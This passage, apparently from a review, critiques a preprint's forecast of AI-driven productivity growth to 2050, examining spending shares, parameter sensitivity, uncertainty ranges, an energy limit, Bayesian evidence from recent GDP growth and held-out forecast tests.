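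Spending data offer an easier way than regression to separate the contributions of the inputs to research. If a laboratory minimises its costs, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by that input's share of spending. For example, if experimental compute makes up 60% of the budget, 1% more of it raises effort by 0.6%. If the laboratory allocates its budget badly, its spending reflects its beliefs about each input rather than the input's actual contribution. The shares also apply only to the present mix of inputs, so we cannot use them to predict what would happen if agents became a hundred times cheaper and experiments did not.

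A trial that assigned labour and compute at random would remove the correlation between them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the trial cheaper by using AI agents in place of people. The results would then apply to human researchers only if they depend on experiments to the same degree as AI agents do.

### A short record joined to a long one

Growth history covers well over a century, but useful AI data cover only a few years. In the preprint, the AI data hardly affect the joint forecast for 2050. Raising b, the parameter estimated from AI models, by 1% lowers projected TFP growth in that year by only 0.03%, while the same increase in the assumed efficiency with which investment creates AI capital raises it by 0.47%. For an 80-year horizon, the preprint gives the effect of b as 0.81% in one passage and 0.03% in a table, so its long-run importance is unclear.

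The 95% range for TFP growth in 2050, 3.5% to 5.4%, also rests on an assumed 10% error in the calibration targets. It does not account for the possibility that AI's present share of research is 2% instead of 41%, or that the equation is wrong. In a separate proof, the preprint adds a limit on energy, with supply growing by 3% a year. Long-run growth then cannot exceed 3.24%, which is below the entire 95% range for 2050.

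A more complete model, in which AI's earnings pay for more chips and data, requires estimating five additional elasticities by Cunningham and colleagues' count, including the response of economic output to AI capability. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* explains that in models like Davidson's, even if weak links determine the long-run growth rate, automating other tasks can cause a temporary spurt. Data from the spurt would be of little use for predicting the growth that follows it.

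In the preprint's three scenarios, TFP growth in 2050 is 3.3%, 4.2% or 5.6%. This range understates the uncertainty because all three scenarios use the same equation and the same values of λ and β. A more useful set would include one scenario with the historical ratio λ/β, one with weak links in research, and one in which AI's share of research starts near 2%.

Forecasters should also state how likely they considered a break before looking at the data. Using the earlier assumptions about GDP growth, suppose that growth equals its old average for two years. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities that the trend has already risen:

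| Probability before the two years | Probability afterwards, 1-point rise | Probability afterwards, 3-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 10% |

Two years of ordinary GDP growth are fairly strong evidence against a large rise in growth that has already begun, but very weak evidence against a small one. They cannot distinguish constant growth from a model in which AI starts to affect GDP in 2035, because both predict ordinary growth now.

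Held-out forecasts are a good way to check whether a model fits data that were not used to build it. The preprint attempts one for 2020–2024, but it calibrates the model on data from 2024–2025 and compares the results with benchmarks constructed for the paper. A stronger test would fix the model's parameters in advance and publish its predictions for capability, research spending and productivity each year. Epoch AI already tests capability curves this way, though its earliest fits use as few as four or five observations and its main criterion covers only six months. Success over six months would justify trusting a model for the next six months, but it could not validate a growth forecast for 2050.
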